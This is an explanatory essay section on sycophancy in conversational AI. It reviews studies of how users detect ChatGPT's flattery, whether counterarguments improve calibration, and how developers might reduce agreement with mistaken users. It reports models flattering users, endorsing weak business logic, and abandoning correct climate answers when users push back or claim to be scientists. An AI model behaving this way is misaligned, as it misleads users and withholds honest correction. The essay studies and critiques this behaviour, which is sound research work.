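Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people notice sycophancy in ordinary use. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Some users recognised flattery by stock phrases, such as "Perfect" at the start of every reply. Others compared the answer with another source, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed.

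Some users tested the chatbot with ideas they knew were bad. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported that too. Proposing bad ideas is probably the most useful of these tests, because it shows how often the assistant agrees when the user is wrong. Stock phrases are a poorer guide, since an assistant can open with a compliment and then give a correct answer, or agree with a mistake in a neutral tone.

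Some users who noticed the flattery wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, while others switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of telling the chatbot about feeling unwell after eating a banana and suspecting an allergy. Another skipped reading the compliments, which saves time but doesn't correct one-sided evidence in the rest of the reply.

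People can also overcorrect. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, decided that this confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery, and lost all motivation to continue. If the praise was worthless, it wasn't evidence for or against the project, so the user should have gone back to the confidence they had before the praise.

Noshin and colleagues did not measure whether any of these strategies made people more accurate. People who never notice flattery are unlikely to post about it, so we can't tell from the forum how common such awareness is. A simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that awareness helps but doesn't fully protect people, since even a simulated user who knew about the flattery was sometimes misled.

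### Hearing the other side

A user can also look for reasons to doubt an answer, or ask the assistant for them. Writing down contradicting reasons modestly improved calibration in Koriat and colleagues' experiment, and considering the opposite reduced bias in how people judged evidence. Reasons supplied by an AI have had mixed results. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reading arguments for and against a claim made people doubt ChatGPT's correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones.

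In Palod and colleagues' study, people seemed slightly more selective about which answers they accepted when they saw arguments on both sides. Of the answers they accepted, 59% were right, compared with about 56% when they saw only a supporting explanation. The gain is small and could easily be due to chance.

Counterarguments help users tell their correct beliefs from their mistaken ones only if they are more convincing when the user is wrong. A capable chatbot can argue against almost any claim, and if it argues equally well against true and false ones, users will become less confident in both. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective assistant lowered people's confidence more often than the default assistant did. But the discussions were about policies without a known right answer, so the study couldn't show whether the people who became less sure were the ones who were wrong.

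### Changing the assistant

Developers can try to change the model's behavior directly, most simply by placing an instruction before the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes two such instructions as baselines. The gentler one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing with it. The more assertive one tells the model to treat users' claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because they push back. It also asks the model to point out missing evidence, which could help with one-sided replies where a change of tone would not.

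The distinction between general and selective remedies also applies to the assistant. Reducing its agreement only with users who are wrong can justify more confidence when it does agree, while reducing all agreement by the same proportion only makes agreement rarer. Suppose a model agrees with every user who is right and with 60% of those who are wrong. A user who is 60% confident should become about 71% confident when it agrees. If the developer cuts only its agreement with wrong users by two-thirds, to 20%, that user should become about 88% confident. If the developer instead cuts all agreement by two-thirds, the model agrees with 33% of right users and 20% of wrong ones, and the user should still become only about 71% confident.

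Such selective changes seem technically possible. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes research presented in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Four researchers found separate patterns inside language models for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement. By adjusting these patterns, they could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without much effect on the other two. A developer could in principle reduce a model's agreement with mistaken users without reducing well-founded agreement. The study changed how models behave, but doesn't show how this affects users' confidence.

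According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. This figure doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so it doesn't show how much more reliably GPT-5's agreement indicates that a user is right. The article also reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs, and that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

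Other recent tests show that models still abandon correct answers when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives individual models' scores for climate knowledge but not for this test, so the newest models may have done better than the others.

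Illingworth ran a small test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 27 conversations, he defended three false claims about climate change by disagreeing with the chatbot, posing as an expert or inventing evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped telling him he was wrong after he said he was a scientist. If this happens regularly, real experts may be less likely than other users to be corrected on the same mistaken belief.
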